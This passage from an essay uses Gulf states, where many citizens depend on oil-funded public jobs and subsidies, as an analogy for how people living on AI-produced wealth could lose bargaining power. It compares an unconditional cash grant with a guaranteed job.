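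Gulf citizens without jobs are more informative about the need for work, but the evidence conflicts. *The Subjective Wellbeing of Emirati Youth* (Poplavskaya and Karabchuk, 2018) mentions earlier research in which unemployment did little harm to the wellbeing of Emirati men. The conditional claim would lead us to expect this in a rich country where families can support an adult son and many people wait for a government post. But in the paper's own survey of 656 Emiratis aged 18 to 29, those with jobs were happier, and the unemployed were more likely to feel lonely and depressed. Only about sixty of the participants were unemployed, over two-thirds were women, and the researchers questioned them only once. Unemployed people also seemed to enjoy life more than those who combined a job with studying.

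Even if Gulf citizens are content, they depend on the state. After oil prices crashed in 2014, Chan and colleagues write, governments cut subsidies on necessities, people protested, and the authorities often responded with more repression. Citizens used to high public salaries were reluctant to take private jobs, and many lacked the skills for them. Saudi Arabia can no longer afford a public job for every citizen who wants one, according to the Economic Research Forum, and has used quotas and fees to push companies into hiring Saudis instead of foreigners.

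People in a society living on what AI produces could lose bargaining power. Workers can strike, and a government that needs their taxes has some reason to listen to them. People who live on an allowance have neither advantage, and they may not notice while the payments keep coming. Financially dependent wives face a similar risk if the marriage ends.

The analysis published by LSE proposed replacing surplus government jobs with an unconditional cash grant to every adult citizen, like the dividend Alaska pays its residents from oil money. Most Americans in the Blue Rose poll would choose a guaranteed job over an unconditional income. A grant leaves people free to study, start a business or look after a parent, while a guaranteed job gives them a place to go each day and an occupation. Under either policy, someone else decides how much people get, unless they own a share of the machines that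 do the work.
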